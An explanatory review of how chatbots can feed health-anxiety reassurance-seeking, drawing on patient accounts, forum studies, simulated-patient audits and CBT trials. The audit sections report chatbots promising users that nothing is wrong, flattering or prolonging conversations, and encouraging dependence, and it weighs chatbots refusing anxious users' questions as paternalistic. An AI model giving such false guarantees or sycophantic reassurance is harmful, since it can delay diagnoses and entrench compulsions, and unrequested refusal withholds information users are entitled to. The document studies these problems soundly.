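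The answers to a single survey question can hide opposite reactions in people with high and low health anxiety, just as averages can in the research on web searching. A phone diary would help researchers detect these differences. They could give people the Short Health Anxiety Inventory at the start, then ask them to rate their anxiety just before they ask a chatbot each health question, just after the answer and again the next day.

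## Accounts of repeated reassurance-seeking with chatbots

The surveys of chatbot users didn't record whether people kept asking after they had an answer. Most of the evidence on that comes from individual patients, therapists and online forums. It shows how someone can get stuck asking a chatbot for reassurance, but not how often this happens. In the longest account, a man with panic disorder found repeated reassurance from ChatGPT helpful, though he also had a counsellor, medication and friends to call.

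### George Mallon's cancer scare

In *The ChatGPT Symptom Spiral* (The Atlantic, April 2026), Sage Lazzaro describes George Mallon, a 46-year-old in Liverpool. A blood test at a routine check-up suggested that he might have blood cancer. While he waited for further tests, he talked to ChatGPT about it every day. He estimates that he spent at least 100 hours doing so in ten days.

The follow-up tests found no cancer, but for months Mallon kept asking ChatGPT about every bodily sensation, convinced that he had a different cancer, multiple sclerosis or ALS. These conversations prompted him to see several specialists and have MRI scans of his head, neck and spine. He eventually got help from a mental-health coach and started taking anxiety medication. When Lazzaro first spoke to him, he had gone seven months without asking ChatGPT about symptoms. A few months later, he told her that he had briefly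 started again.

Mallon had good reason to worry while he waited for the tests, but much less reason once the results came back clear. He described those first two weeks as a "crazy Ferris wheel of emotion and fear", yet he thanked ChatGPT at night for its help. This fits the idea that unpredictable relief keeps people searching.

Mallon believes the cancer scare and ChatGPT together caused his health anxiety, and he blames the chatbot for prolonging it after his results came back clear. Nobody can check either claim, because a cancer scare alone can leave someone anxious, and without ChatGPT he might have spent those months on Google. The second claim is more plausible, since he was still using ChatGPT heavily after the original reason for his fear had gone.

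Other patients feel calmer after asking a chatbot about cancer. Freethink's *Second opinions in the age of ChatGPT* quotes a man with prostate cancer who said ChatGPT had relieved much of his anxiety. ChatGPT suggested that he balance his surgeon's opinion with a radiation oncologist's, and he then saw experts at a cancer centre. A specialist could answer his question, whereas Mallon wanted to know that nothing at all was wrong with him.

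### What therapists have noticed

Lazzaro, who has had health anxiety, also interviewed four therapists who treat it, including her own. All four had clients who sought reassurance from chatbots, and all worried that this would prolong the anxiety. The psychologist Lisa Levine called chatbots "even more reinforcing than Googling" because the answers are immediate and personal. For some of her clients, asking a chatbot had become a new compulsion.

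Lazzaro found some people in online health-anxiety communities who said AI had made them worse and others who said it had calmed them. She reports that psychologists worry most about the second group, because treatment involves learning to live with uncertainty without seeking reassurance. This concern follows from the standard model of health anxiety, but it makes the model hard to test with personal accounts, since feeling worse and feeling better can both count as signs of harm. A therapist would need to know whether the person asked again to distinguish useful relief from the start of another cycle of reassurance-seeking.

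The psychiatrist Elias Aboujaoude, who treats OCD and anxiety at Stanford, describes a similar pattern in an interview with Hepburn, *Is AI Triggering Anxiety and OCD?* One of his patients, a perfectionist, used to spend three or four hours planning a business trip and now spends 10 to 12 hours doing so with a chatbot. The example does not involve illness, but unlike most of these accounts, it includes a figure from before the person used a chatbot.

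Aboujaoude also suspects that chatbots are causing anxiety in people who never had it before, and is now studying this. He thinks such effects are far more widespread than the suicides and psychoses that have drawn most of the attention, but he gives no count. Therapists mainly see people who are struggling, and a woman who asks a chatbot about a lump, gets a sensible answer and books an appointment has no reason to mention it in therapy.

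### What people write on Reddit

Barkhuff (2026), in *Reassurance Robots*, analysed 100 posts from a Reddit forum for people with OCD. She searched for "AI" and "ChatGPT", sorted the results by relevance and took the first 100 that qualified. Of these, 31 described compulsions that involved AI, 35 described obsessions about AI, and 38 discussed other matters. A few posts were in more than one group. The compulsions involving AI were asking for reassurance, confessing and getting AI to make decisions.

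Many of the people who used AI for reassurance described it as reassurance-seeking and asked on the forum how to stop. One had become more anxious since starting to use ChatGPT and wondered whether it was the cause. Another thought their friends believed they had recovered, but they were sending the same worries to ChatGPT.

Most posts about AI were negative, but some were not. One person said that AI reassurance always got them out of a spiral. Another said that confessing to ChatGPT had helped a lot, but then panicked about the privacy of the conversations. The chatbots' behaviour varied too. One person reported that ChatGPT had stopped answering their requests for reassurance, while another said that AI had encouraged their compulsions.

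Barkhuff looked only at posts that mentioned AI, and Reddit's relevance ranking determined which ones she read, so the figure of 31 in 100 does not show what share of people with OCD use AI compulsively. She also did all the coding herself. She has OCD, which may have helped her recognise compulsions but could also have influenced how she read ambiguous posts.

Most of the posts weren't about illness. The 35 posts about obsessions were about AI itself, including fears that it would destroy the world or that a teacher would wrongly accuse the writer of using it. Of the compulsions Barkhuff quotes, the closest to a medical worry is someone repeatedly asking AI whether they might be pregnant.

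Still, OCD and health anxiety have enough in common for the posts to be relevant. *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?* found that both groups sought reassurance in response to intrusive thoughts, doubts or sensations that they took as a threat. Both found the urge hard to resist and said it took up time and interfered with their lives. People with health anxiety were less likely than those with OCD to seek emotional support in addition to reassurance.

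A much larger analysis found more favourable views. Aghakhani and Rezapour (2026), in *Like a Therapist, But Not*, collected 5,126 posts about using AI for emotional support or therapy from 47 mental-health communities on Reddit, including 392 from an OCD forum and nearly 500 from an anxiety forum. Language models classified most of the posts as neutral about AI, and more of the rest as positive than negative. People who used AI for companionship more often reported problems such as dependence or worsening symptoms. *I've talked to ChatGPT about my issues last night* (2025), which analysed posts on a forum for ChatGPT users, also found that people generally valued the chatbot's support, including its reassurance.

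The choice of forum probably explains some of the difference. People on an OCD forum often know that seeking reassurance can be a compulsion, and they warn each other about it. Someone who asks ChatGPT about the same mole every night might call this wonderful support on a ChatGPT forum and a relapse on an OCD forum. Each post also describes only one moment, so someone who writes a positive post may be asking again an hour later.

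### Three years of panic attacks

*Can I Trust My Body?* (Pan, Hui and Prpa, 2026) gives the most detailed account of repeated reassurance. Pan, a researcher in his twenties with panic disorder, studied his own use of ChatGPT from May 2023 to July 2026. Panic attacks are sudden surges of fear with symptoms such as a racing heart or breathlessness, and Pan sometimes mistook his for a heart attack or a stroke.

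One man had 87 chatbot conversations about panic and related health worries, and recorded 43 episodes of panic-like symptoms. He used ChatGPT in 31 of them. Of the 792 replies he analysed, 207 mainly explained a symptom, 155 mainly checked whether he needed outside help and 114 mainly reassured him. Another 97 mainly pointed out that he was checking or asking repeatedly and suggested that he stop.

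Over the three years, he had full panic attacks much less often. When his symptoms were mild, ChatGPT's explanations and reassurance often helped him cope, and he called friends or family much less. He also felt less absorbed in looking up illnesses than when he relied on search engines.

At least one explanation had a lasting effect. When Pan's hands and feet went numb and he feared a stroke, ChatGPT explained that rapid breathing could cause this. He doesn't recall the symptom troubling him after autumn 2025. This fits the research on doctors, which suggests that an explanation can keep helping after the conversation ends. But in the same conversation, ChatGPT also mentioned breathing into a paper bag, which Pan and colleagues note is unsafe.

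Other conversations look more like the cycle therapists describe. Pan once measured his blood pressure more than 30 times in half an hour while reporting readings to ChatGPT. It reassured him at first, but then told him he was using the monitor to feel safe and should stop. His records don't show whether he did. In January 2026, ChatGPT told him he could stop monitoring if his blood pressure stayed within a certain range for 48 to 72 hours. He then asked whether his blood pressure was stable now, and ChatGPT said it was and offered more criteria.

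After he took a prescribed sedative during one attack, ChatGPT listed the drug's serious side effects, and he began to worry about those instead.

Pan and colleagues acknowledge that ChatGPT's reassurance could be dangerous if Pan accepted it when he needed a medical assessment. A psychiatrist they consulted stressed that doctors should consider a person's age, existing illnesses and especially risk of heart disease before recommending this kind of support more widely. A 60-year-old with chest pain might describe it much as Pan did and feel just as relieved by the reply, but have a much higher chance of a heart attack.

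Pan's counsellor worried instead that ChatGPT would agree with him too readily and that relying on it could draw him away from other people. Friends or family could sometimes interrupt his checking unprompted, for instance by encouraging him to take off the watch that showed his heart rate. ChatGPT could respond to the checking only if he mentioned it.

The study can't show that ChatGPT caused Pan's improvement, because he also saw the counsellor every month, took an antidepressant for much of the period and used sedatives in at least 25 of the 43 episodes. Panic attacks also peak within minutes, so he would often have felt calmer by the end of a long conversation whatever ChatGPT had written. Pan selected and interpreted the records himself, and his co-authors didn't see the private ones. Still, his case shows that someone can repeatedly ask a chatbot for reassurance over several years while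 their condition improves.

### Case reports and patients' views

A teaching case from the SODP Learning Collaborative on Patient AI Use deals more directly with worry about illness. It describes "Ashton", a 17-year-old with OCD centred on skin cancer, without specifying whether he is a real patient. His father had skin cancer when Ashton was about ten. At 15, Ashton spent about three hours a day checking his skin, but he improved considerably during his first year of therapy.

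Then, over two months, Ashton secretly uploaded photographs of marks on his skin and asked AI whether they looked cancerous. The replies were measured and medically reasonable, and suggested the marks weren't obviously concerning. He felt better briefly, but each new mark started another round of checking. He also went back to asking his parents for reassurance.

The case illustrates how a sensible answer can still become part of a compulsion, which tests of accuracy or triage wouldn't detect. But Ashton's relapse and his use of AI happened over the same two months, so something else may have made him more anxious and led him to the chatbot.

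*Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult* (Armstrong, 2026) describes "Hailey", a patient in her mid-20s with generalised anxiety disorder and depression. She asked ChatGPT how her emails sounded, what a boyfriend's messages meant and whether graduate schools would accept her. She used it several times a day when her life was uncertain, but could go days without it when things were settled. She told it not to sugarcoat its answers, then asked whether it was "just saying that". Asking for predictions about her applications made her more distressed, but she found it hard to stop.

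Armstrong acknowledges that the report can't show that ChatGPT caused Hailey's difficulties. Hailey already doubted herself and sought reassurance from other people. None of the questions Armstrong describes was about illness, but Hailey's unsuccessful attempts to make the answers more trustworthy resemble the way someone with health anxiety doubts a normal test result.

A writer with OCD gives a similar account in Prospect's *Why I should never have used ChatGPT as an OCD therapist* (2025). ChatGPT calmed her during a panic attack, so she kept turning to it over the following weeks. She stopped after it repeatedly advised her to make a drastic life choice she didn't want to make, and concluded that it had been encouraging her to ruminate.

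*Perspectives of Individuals With Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder on the Role of Artificial Intelligence* (Frank, 2026) reports interviews with 24 adults with OCD, held between May and December 2024. Many worried about AI's accuracy and thought it couldn't replace a clinician's empathy and reassurance. Frank cautions that their OCD may have influenced how much they valued reassurance. The interviews covered digital health technology in general and included only one prepared question about AI, so they provide little evidence of how often the participants sought reassurance from chatbots.

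### Why a chatbot might strengthen the cycle

*The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* (Zaboski, Sugino and King, 2026) suggests that chatbots may be a "supernormal" source of reassurance. The term comes from research on animals, which sometimes respond more strongly to an exaggerated imitation than to the real thing. Herring gull chicks, for example, peck harder at an oversized painted beak than at a parent's. On this theory, an anxious person could find a chatbot's reassurance more tempting than a relative's.

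One reason is that chatbots are always available. If Ashton has to wait until morning to ask his father about a mark, he may discover that the fear fades by itself, but if a chatbot answers within seconds, he learns only that asking brings relief. Golden and Aboujaoude make the related argument that repeated chatbot use reinforces avoidance and prevents people from learning that their fears are mistaken.

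Chatbots can also tailor their answers to a particular fear. Someone who reads on a web page that most moles are harmless can still think theirs is different. A chatbot can respond to details such as the mole's colour, its size and when it started to itch. If the person still has doubts, they can rephrase the question or regenerate the answer until it addresses those doubts.

Finally, a chatbot will keep answering the same question. Aboujaoude notes that a partner who has to confirm three or four times that the stove is off will eventually stop answering, and that the person asking will start to feel embarrassed. The Academy of CBT's *Assessing AI Use in CBT* adds that using AI can make reassurance-seeking less visible. Ashton's parents, for example, didn't know that he was also asking AI, and Pan's family may have been glad to get fewer calls.

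Zaboski and colleagues especially emphasize a chatbot's apparent certainty, but this part of the theory fits medical questions less well. Chatbots often hedge about symptoms and recommend a doctor, who can examine the patient and may sound more certain. If the theory is right, a chatbot that hedges more should do less harm. For worries about illness, the speed and personal detail of a chatbot's answers, and the ability to keep asking endlessly, are probably more important.

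Zaboski and colleagues acknowledge that no study has tested whether reassurance from AI interferes with the learning that treatment depends on. They think a person who answered every question instantly and without limit would have the same effect.

### Whether chatbots are worse than search engines

Clinicians generally expect chatbots to encourage compulsive asking more than search engines do. In a letter titled *Generative AI and reassurance-seeking in OCD*, the Dublin psychiatrists Friars and Flynn (2025) argue that, unlike a static web page, a chatbot keeps giving courteous replies that change with each question. One of the people Barkhuff quotes said that Google also gave them reassurance, but ChatGPT got into the specifics, and it felt like an addiction.

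Pan, by contrast, found chatbots less frightening than web searches, as did several of the health-anxious people Ding and Wang interviewed in China. Both accounts could be right, because a chatbot might cause less alarm each time someone asks but lead them to ask more often. A man who used to frighten himself on Google once a week might now ask ChatGPT 20 questions a day and feel slightly better after each one, but lose more of his time to them.

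To settle this, researchers would need to count how often people return to the same worry with each tool. White and Horvitz did part of that count for web searches, but none of these chatbot accounts includes a comparable figure.

Chatbots are also harder to compare with search engines now that AI answers appear automatically above search results. Another person in Barkhuff's sample described being drawn into new obsessions by these answers, then asking for reassurance about those obsessions too.

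### Why the accounts can't give a rate of harm

Researchers can't calculate from personal accounts alone how often chatbots lead people to seek reassurance repeatedly, because people who use them without harm rarely write about it. Suppose 10,000 people ask a chatbot about a symptom and 100 of them end up repeatedly seeking reassurance. If 20 of those 100 post about their experience, and so do 20 of the other 9,900, half of the posts will describe harm, although only 1% of users experienced it.

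Even a very rare problem would produce many accounts. More than 40 million people ask ChatGPT for medical information every day, according to OpenAI figures cited by The Atlantic. If this harmed only one in 10,000 of them, that would be 4,000 people.

The accounts could also make the problem look rarer than it is. Ashton hid what he was doing. People who don't know that reassurance-seeking can be a compulsion may see nothing to report, and those who feel better after every answer may take the longest to notice a problem.

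Even a reliable count of compulsive users wouldn't show how many would have been fine without a chatbot. Some would have spent the same hours on Google or repeatedly asked their families for reassurance. Counting hours of use wouldn't solve this, because a patient with a complicated illness may need many long conversations, while someone with OCD may ask one short question every night. Zaboski and colleagues therefore propose studying each episode of reassurance-seeking: what doubt prompted the question, how quickly and confidently the chatbot answered, how closely the answer fitted the fear, and how many times the person came back to it.

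## Tests of how chatbots handle requests for reassurance, and proposed remedies

Researchers can measure how often chatbots give in to someone who keeps asking for reassurance, which personal accounts can't show, by sending several chatbots the same requests and scoring the replies. In these tests, chatbots often assured anxious users of things no one could know. But the tests don't measure how such replies affect a real person's anxiety, so the case for most remedies depends on theory and on trials of therapy.

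### How a simulated-user test works

To test how chatbots would respond to the man with the twitching calf, researchers could write a profile of him that covers his age, his symptoms, the doctor who found nothing wrong, and his belief that he can't sleep until he is certain. A language model could then play him in a conversation with the chatbot. It might start by chatting about coffee, mention the twitch a few messages later, ask whether it is harmless, and finally beg for a promise that he doesn't have motor neurone disease.

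Another model, the judge, checks each reply against a written rule, such as one that fails a chatbot for saying the man definitely doesn't have the disease. The researchers record whether the chatbot breaks the rule and at which turn, where a turn is one message and its reply. They can script the man's messages in advance or let the model playing him adapt them to the chatbot's replies. If the chatbot writes "I'm sure you're fine," for example, an adapted message can immediately ask it to promise.

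Using a simulated patient allows the same case to be tested on every chatbot many times without putting real patients at risk. But the simulated patient feels no fear or relief, and repeats his questions only because he is instructed to. The test can therefore show how a chatbot responds to repeated questions, but not whether its replies would lead a real person to ask more.

### Promises of zero risk

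*The Slow Drift of Support* (Cheng, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-3 in simulated conversations with patients. GPT-5.2 wrote 50 patient profiles, played the patients and judged the replies. Each conversation ended at the first violation or after 20 turns. Violations included guaranteeing that nothing was wrong, taking on the role of a doctor or case manager, encouraging the patient to depend on the chatbot, and confirming harmful beliefs.

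| | Scripted pressure | Adaptive pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a violation | 87.3% | 88% |
| Average turn of the first violation | 9.21 | 4.64 |
| Share of violations that were guarantees | 56.5% | 48.5% |

Guarantees were the most common violation under both kinds of pressure. They made up all the violations with panic disorder profiles and usually well over half with OCD profiles. Direct medical advice was much rarer. Cheng and colleagues argue that avoiding absolute guarantees should therefore be a core clinical rule for chatbots, not just a matter of tone.

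The rates don't show how often chatbots make such promises to ordinary users, because the simulated patients were designed to elicit them. Each profile also had its own list of violations. If the panic profiles mainly listed guarantees, chatbots had little opportunity to commit any other kind of violation.

The average of nine turns under scripted pressure is also weaker evidence that chatbots give in gradually than it seems. The scripts built up slowly, and one patient spent the first six turns talking about her café job and her roommate. A chatbot that gave in the first time she pressed it would still have seemed to resist for several turns. The result does show that a single-message test would miss many of these failures.

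### An audit checked by clinicians

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, tested nine chatbots on a wider range of users. They created 30 simulated users by combining five vulnerabilities, including OCD, with six aims, including reassurance. Each user had three conversations with each chatbot, 810 in total. A judge model scored the chatbot's behaviour from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

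To validate the scores, 27 clinicians rated 488 exchanges. Their ratings correlated with the model's at 0.49 and with one another's at 0.41. The model's ratings therefore agreed with the clinicians' about as well as the clinicians agreed with one another, but this is not a demanding standard because the clinicians often disagreed.

Concern was lowest for users with OCD and for users who wanted reassurance. This seems to contradict Cheng and colleagues, but the two teams measured different things. In Cheng's test, a single "you will definitely be fine" ended a conversation as a failure. On a general scale of harm, the same sentence seems mild compared with encouraging a user with mania to act on a reckless plan.

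Weilnhammer and colleagues also analysed 13 separate measures of risk and found that the overall concern score mostly reflected behaviours such as reinforcing false beliefs and helping with risky actions. Reassurance, avoidance and dependence fell partly on a separate dimension, where the OCD conversations tended towards these three behaviours. A chatbot could therefore reassure the user and still get a low concern score. The scores for OCD were also higher when the user wanted to depend on the chatbot or needed help with a risky plan.

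Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02. Anthropic's Claude models had played the users and judged the replies, so the researchers repeated the test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 in both roles. Its score rose to 1.9, still lower than any other model's in the main test.

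In a further experiment, the researchers replaced the first reply in a conversation that scored 7 or more with a calmer one and let the conversation continue. For at least the next five turns, the chatbot's replies were less concerning by an average of about 0.4 points. The researchers suggest that developers could use a similar check to rewrite risky replies before users see them. The improvement was small, and the experiment measured only the chatbot's behaviour because no real users took part.

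### Replies to real pleas for reassurance

For the bachelor's thesis *Dynamics of Reassurance-Seeking in Human–LLM Interaction* at Leiden University, Wang (2026) collected 360 Reddit posts that sought reassurance, a third of them about threats to health or safety, and gave each one to four models. Wang then used GPT-5.4 to check each reply for eight behaviours. The table gives three of these behaviours.

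| Model | Excessive certainty | Prolonged the discussion | Named the reassurance-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 82% | 91% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68% | 69% | 38% |
| Qwen-3.6 | 98% | 3% | 19% |
| Gemma-4 | 96% | 1% | 23% |

Qwen and Gemma, whose weights anyone can download, tended to give a firm answer and stop. GPT-5.4 and Claude gave less certain answers but were much more likely to keep the user talking. A firm answer might be better for someone with one passing worry, but either approach could keep someone who asks every night coming back for reassurance.

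One post came from a 21-year-old who constantly checked for signs of ALS and wanted reassurance that thinking about the disease couldn't cause it. GPT-5.4 gave that reassurance, suggested a single non-emergency appointment, explained that reassurance helps briefly before health anxiety "asks for more", and recommended slow breathing. Although it had described the cycle accurately, it then invited the user to repeat it by offering to go through the frightening symptoms and consider whether they fitted anxiety better than ALS.

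The judge, GPT-5.4, marked the opening of that reply as excessive certainty, although thinking about ALS can't cause it. The percentages in the table therefore include some certainty that was warranted. Three people checked how GPT-5.4 identified reassurance-seeking posts and agreed with it closely, but nobody checked its scoring of the replies, some of which it had written. Each model also answered each post only once, so the thesis can't show how a model responds when someone asks for reassurance a fifth time.

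### Why restraint in giving advice is a different matter

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, scored models on "advice restraint" across emotional-support scenarios. One model played the user and another scored the replies out of 10. GPT-5 scored 2.44 points lower than GPT-4.1. The score measures whether a chatbot listens before offering advice, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4.1 was better at withholding reassurance. A chatbot could score well by acknowledging a man's fear about his calf without telling him to drink less coffee, even if it also told him he was fine.

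Instructing GPT-5 to reflect and validate the user's feelings, and to give advice only if asked, raised its score by 3.46 points. The rise was about half as large when two judges from other companies did the scoring. GPT-5.4 reversed most of the earlier drop in score without the instruction.

GPT-5 could evidently hold back but didn't by default, which suggests that a simple instruction might also change how a chatbot handles repeated questions. Developers would have to word it carefully, though. Huang and colleagues also tested a chatbot that always declined to help and gave out crisis numbers, and it scored only 2.0 for restraint because the judge read its replies as dismissive.

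### Newer models and developers' policies

The newest models in this research did very well on a different problem, responding to patients who may be at risk. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 models on 200 simulated patients, most of whom were at risk from suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse. GPT-5.5 had the best overall score, almost 99 out of 100, and Claude Fable 5 had the best score for handling risk, about 96. Across all versions tested, models averaged 99.8 for clinical judgement but only 79.9 for exploring the risk, which includes asking the patient about it.

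These results don't show how the models handle reassurance-seeking. A chatbot may respond well to a suicidal user and still answer the same question about a mole every night. The low scores for exploring risk are still relevant, because a chatbot has to ask questions to tell an old worry from a new symptom.

Developers' published tests have had a similar focus. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026) describes a 40-turn test of suicide and self-harm risk that OpenAI reported in October 2025. The August version of GPT-5 gave desirable replies less often as conversations got longer, while the October version was more stable. Anthropic reported results from its own multi-turn tests of these risks in December 2025, but only as overall rates.

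OpenAI also said in October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. It described the problem mainly as people becoming exclusively attached to ChatGPT at the expense of their relationships, wellbeing or obligations. The man worried about his calf could ask about it every night without being attached in this way. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, covers more cases because its test is whether a person would, on reflection, endorse their reliance. Someone who can't stop asking about ALS probably wouldn't, but a chatbot still has to recognise the pattern and decide how to respond.

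### Three replies to the fifth identical question

Suppose the man with the twitching calf asks a chatbot the same question for the fifth time in one evening, though nothing has changed. An assurance that he doesn't have motor neurone disease might make him feel better at once, but the chatbot can't rule the disease out. The assurance could delay his diagnosis if he is one of the very few people who do have the disease, and even if he is healthy, it reinforces his habit of asking.

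A more defensive chatbot could list everything that makes muscles twitch, including motor neurone disease, nerve damage and thyroid problems, and urge him to see a doctor. That lowers the risk of missing something, but it also makes illness seem more likely and gives him several new things to check. He may take the longer answer as a sign that the chatbot has changed its mind.

The chatbot could instead write: "A twitch without weakness is very unlikely to be motor neurone disease. See a doctor if the leg becomes weak or thin. You've asked this five times tonight, and nothing you've described has changed." This reply is honest about the risk and interrupts the cycle, so it fits the standard model of health anxiety best. But he may feel scolded, or get up to test the leg for weakness. The first sentence reassures him, so it could still reward him for asking. If he had mentioned for the first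 time that his foot was dragging, the last sentence would be dangerously wrong.

None of the studies described here has compared these replies in worried people.

### What the proposed remedies can do

**Stating base rates** helps most when someone has overestimated a danger, like the woman with the headache. But there may be no figure that fits the person, and no figure will satisfy someone who needs the risk to be zero. Repeating a figure five times also turns it from information into reassurance.

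A chatbot could ask what the person fears, what has changed since they last asked, and what they would do with another answer. The replies might reveal a new symptom or show that the person already has all the information available. But questions also keep the conversation going, which Wang considers a way of reinforcing reassurance-seeking, so one question about what has changed is easier to justify than an open invitation to discuss every sensation.

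To limit repeated answers, a chatbot could refer the person to its earlier answer instead of writing a new one each time. Pan and colleagues propose "closure" as a design aim, meaning that a chatbot should help someone finish checking. To help someone who returns on different days, the chatbot would have to remember earlier conversations, and the person could still ask another chatbot.

An abrupt refusal is riskier. Morrin points out that people who leave psychotherapy early tend to do worse, and that being unexpectedly disconnected from a crisis line can interrupt recovery. This doesn't prove that a chatbot's refusal does harm, since people who leave therapy early may already be doing badly. But it's a good reason to test how a chatbot ends a conversation before assuming that stopping is safe.

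OpenAI added reminders to take a break during long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025. A reminder might have helped George Mallon during his long conversations about cancer. It wouldn't reach someone who asks one short question every night, and it could interrupt a patient who needs a long conversation to understand a complicated treatment. For reassurance-seeking, the number of times someone returns to a question is a better trigger than session length.

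Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, randomly assigned 500 people to see either a standard disclaimer or one of four fuller explanations of chatbots' risks. The fuller explanations lowered trust in chatbots for health information by 0.45 standard deviations, and health-specific ones lowered it further. Overall, they didn't make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot, though confidence rose among those who knew more about AI and fell among those who least enjoyed analytical thinking.

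The experiment didn't measure anxiety. Lower trust could protect people from false reassurance, but it could also make a correct answer less calming and lead anxious people to look for another answer.

**Referral to therapy.** A chatbot can suggest treatment to someone whose worry takes up hours of the day. Referring everyone who asks about a mole would also be overcautious, so tests have to include people with different levels of need. *Please Reach Out* (2026) describes test messages based on standard anxiety and depression questionnaires, graded from no symptom to severe. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) describes one severe case of OCD in the words of a clinician, a sibling, and the patient. The patient's message is closer to what a chatbot would receive, because it is misspelt and mentions hand-washing until the skin is raw, but not a diagnosis of contamination obsessions.

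### Evidence from trials of therapy

The strongest evidence for interrupting reassurance-seeking is indirect and comes from cognitive-behavioural therapy (CBT). In CBT for health anxiety, patients examine their frightening explanations for their symptoms and gradually cut down on checking, searching and asking for reassurance.

Peter Tyrer and colleagues published the best-known trial of CBT for severe health anxiety in *The Lancet* in 2014. They randomly assigned 444 patients at English hospital clinics to a short course of CBT or usual care. A year later, scores on the Health Anxiety Inventory had fallen by about three points more in the CBT group. Only about 14% of that group had reached a normal level of health anxiety, compared with 7% of the usual-care group.

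Jill Newby and Eoin McElroy's 2020 trial is more relevant to chatbots because it measured cyberchondria. Of 82 people with severe health anxiety, half had CBT over the internet and half had general education, monitoring and support from a clinician. After treatment, cyberchondria scores were about 1.1 standard deviations lower in the CBT group, a large difference. Further analysis suggested that the fall in cyberchondria accounted for some of the improvement in health anxiety, as the standard model predicts. But the two may have improved together for another reason, since the trial didn't test the effect of searching less on its own.

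For the same reason, neither trial can show that a chatbot would help by declining to repeat itself. CBT patients learn why reassurance keeps their anxiety going, agree to try going without it, and practise for weeks. A chatbot that tells a user they are asking for the fifth time offers one small part of that treatment, when the user may be too frightened to consider it. The trials support referral to CBT much more directly than they support any particular wording of a reply.

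### Whether withholding reassurance is paternalistic or dangerous

Adults are entitled to ask about their own bodies as often as they like, and a chatbot has no authority to decide that someone has heard enough. Therapists who decline to reassure a patient have usually assessed the patient first and explained what they are doing. A company that quietly programmed a chatbot to stop answering anxious users would skip both steps.

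This is a strong objection to refusing information, but a weaker one to pointing out that the information hasn't changed, because the man who asks five times still gets an honest answer and advice about when to see a doctor. Asking for consent could address much of the remaining concern. A chatbot could explain the cycle when someone is calm and ask whether they would like it to mention repeated questions in future. Some of the people most caught up in the cycle would probably say no.

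The danger of missing a new symptom is harder to resolve. Someone with health anxiety can also develop a serious illness, and a chatbot that has classed them as anxious might discount a symptom they first mention in their fifth message.

Tests with simulated patients suggest that this is a real risk, at least with older models. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had simulated patients report the same medical conditions in different styles. Some described their symptoms accurately, while others exaggerated them, played them down or behaved like people with cyberchondria. The correct level of urgency depended only on the condition, so a model had to judge urgency regardless of style.

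Samanta and colleagues tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models and found that larger models were better at recognising how a patient communicated, but this didn't reliably help them judge urgency. They also judged urgency less well when they took part in the conversation than when they only read the patient's messages. The models tested are far behind current ones, so the size of the problem may have changed. But recognising that someone is anxious and recognising that they are ill are separate abilities, and developers should test both before they let a chatbot limit its answers.

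Repeated checking can also be part of medical care. A patient whose doctor told her to measure her blood pressure twice a day may report every reading to a chatbot. Pan and colleagues distinguish such monitoring from reassurance-seeking. The chatbot could ask who recommended the checks and what reading should prompt a call, then help her follow that plan without adding its own thresholds.

A cautiously designed chatbot would check each repeated message for new information before mentioning the repetition. It would also give the warning signs of serious illness at least once, even if that sometimes leads an anxious person to check more.

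### Measuring the person as well as the text

The two men described at the start had the same symptom and read the same reply, but one went to bed and the other began testing his leg. A judge model would give the reply the same score in both cases. It can detect a guarantee or the omission of a warning sign, but the text alone doesn't show whether the reader is anxious or will ask again later that night.

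Morrin makes this argument about mental health more broadly, noting that people in very different states can write similar messages and that some of the patients at highest risk say the least. Morrin proposes that researchers follow whole conversations turn by turn and also question the participants. After a short chat, participants would report how certain they feel, whether they would still consider evidence against their view, how agitated or aroused they are, and how strongly they want to continue. Researchers would then find out how participants slept and what they did.

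Morrin focuses mainly on delusions and suicidal crises, where growing certainty can be an obvious danger. Certainty is harder to interpret in health anxiety. A man who becomes surer that his calf is healthy may have understood a good explanation, or he may have accepted reassurance that will stop helping by morning. The urge to continue is probably more informative. If he is less agitated but still badly wants to ask again, the reply has relieved him without ending the cycle of seeking reassurance.

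Morrin also wants researchers to compare short tests with real conversations, which can run to hundreds of messages over days or weeks. Patients could donate their transcripts and let researchers link them to their health records, under strict privacy controls. Researchers studying reassurance-seeking could then check whether someone had asked the same question before and whether a doctor later found an illness. They could also run supervised experiments, randomly assigning volunteers to different chatbot settings, such as one that gives a guarantee or one that points out the repetition, and recording how soon each person asks again.
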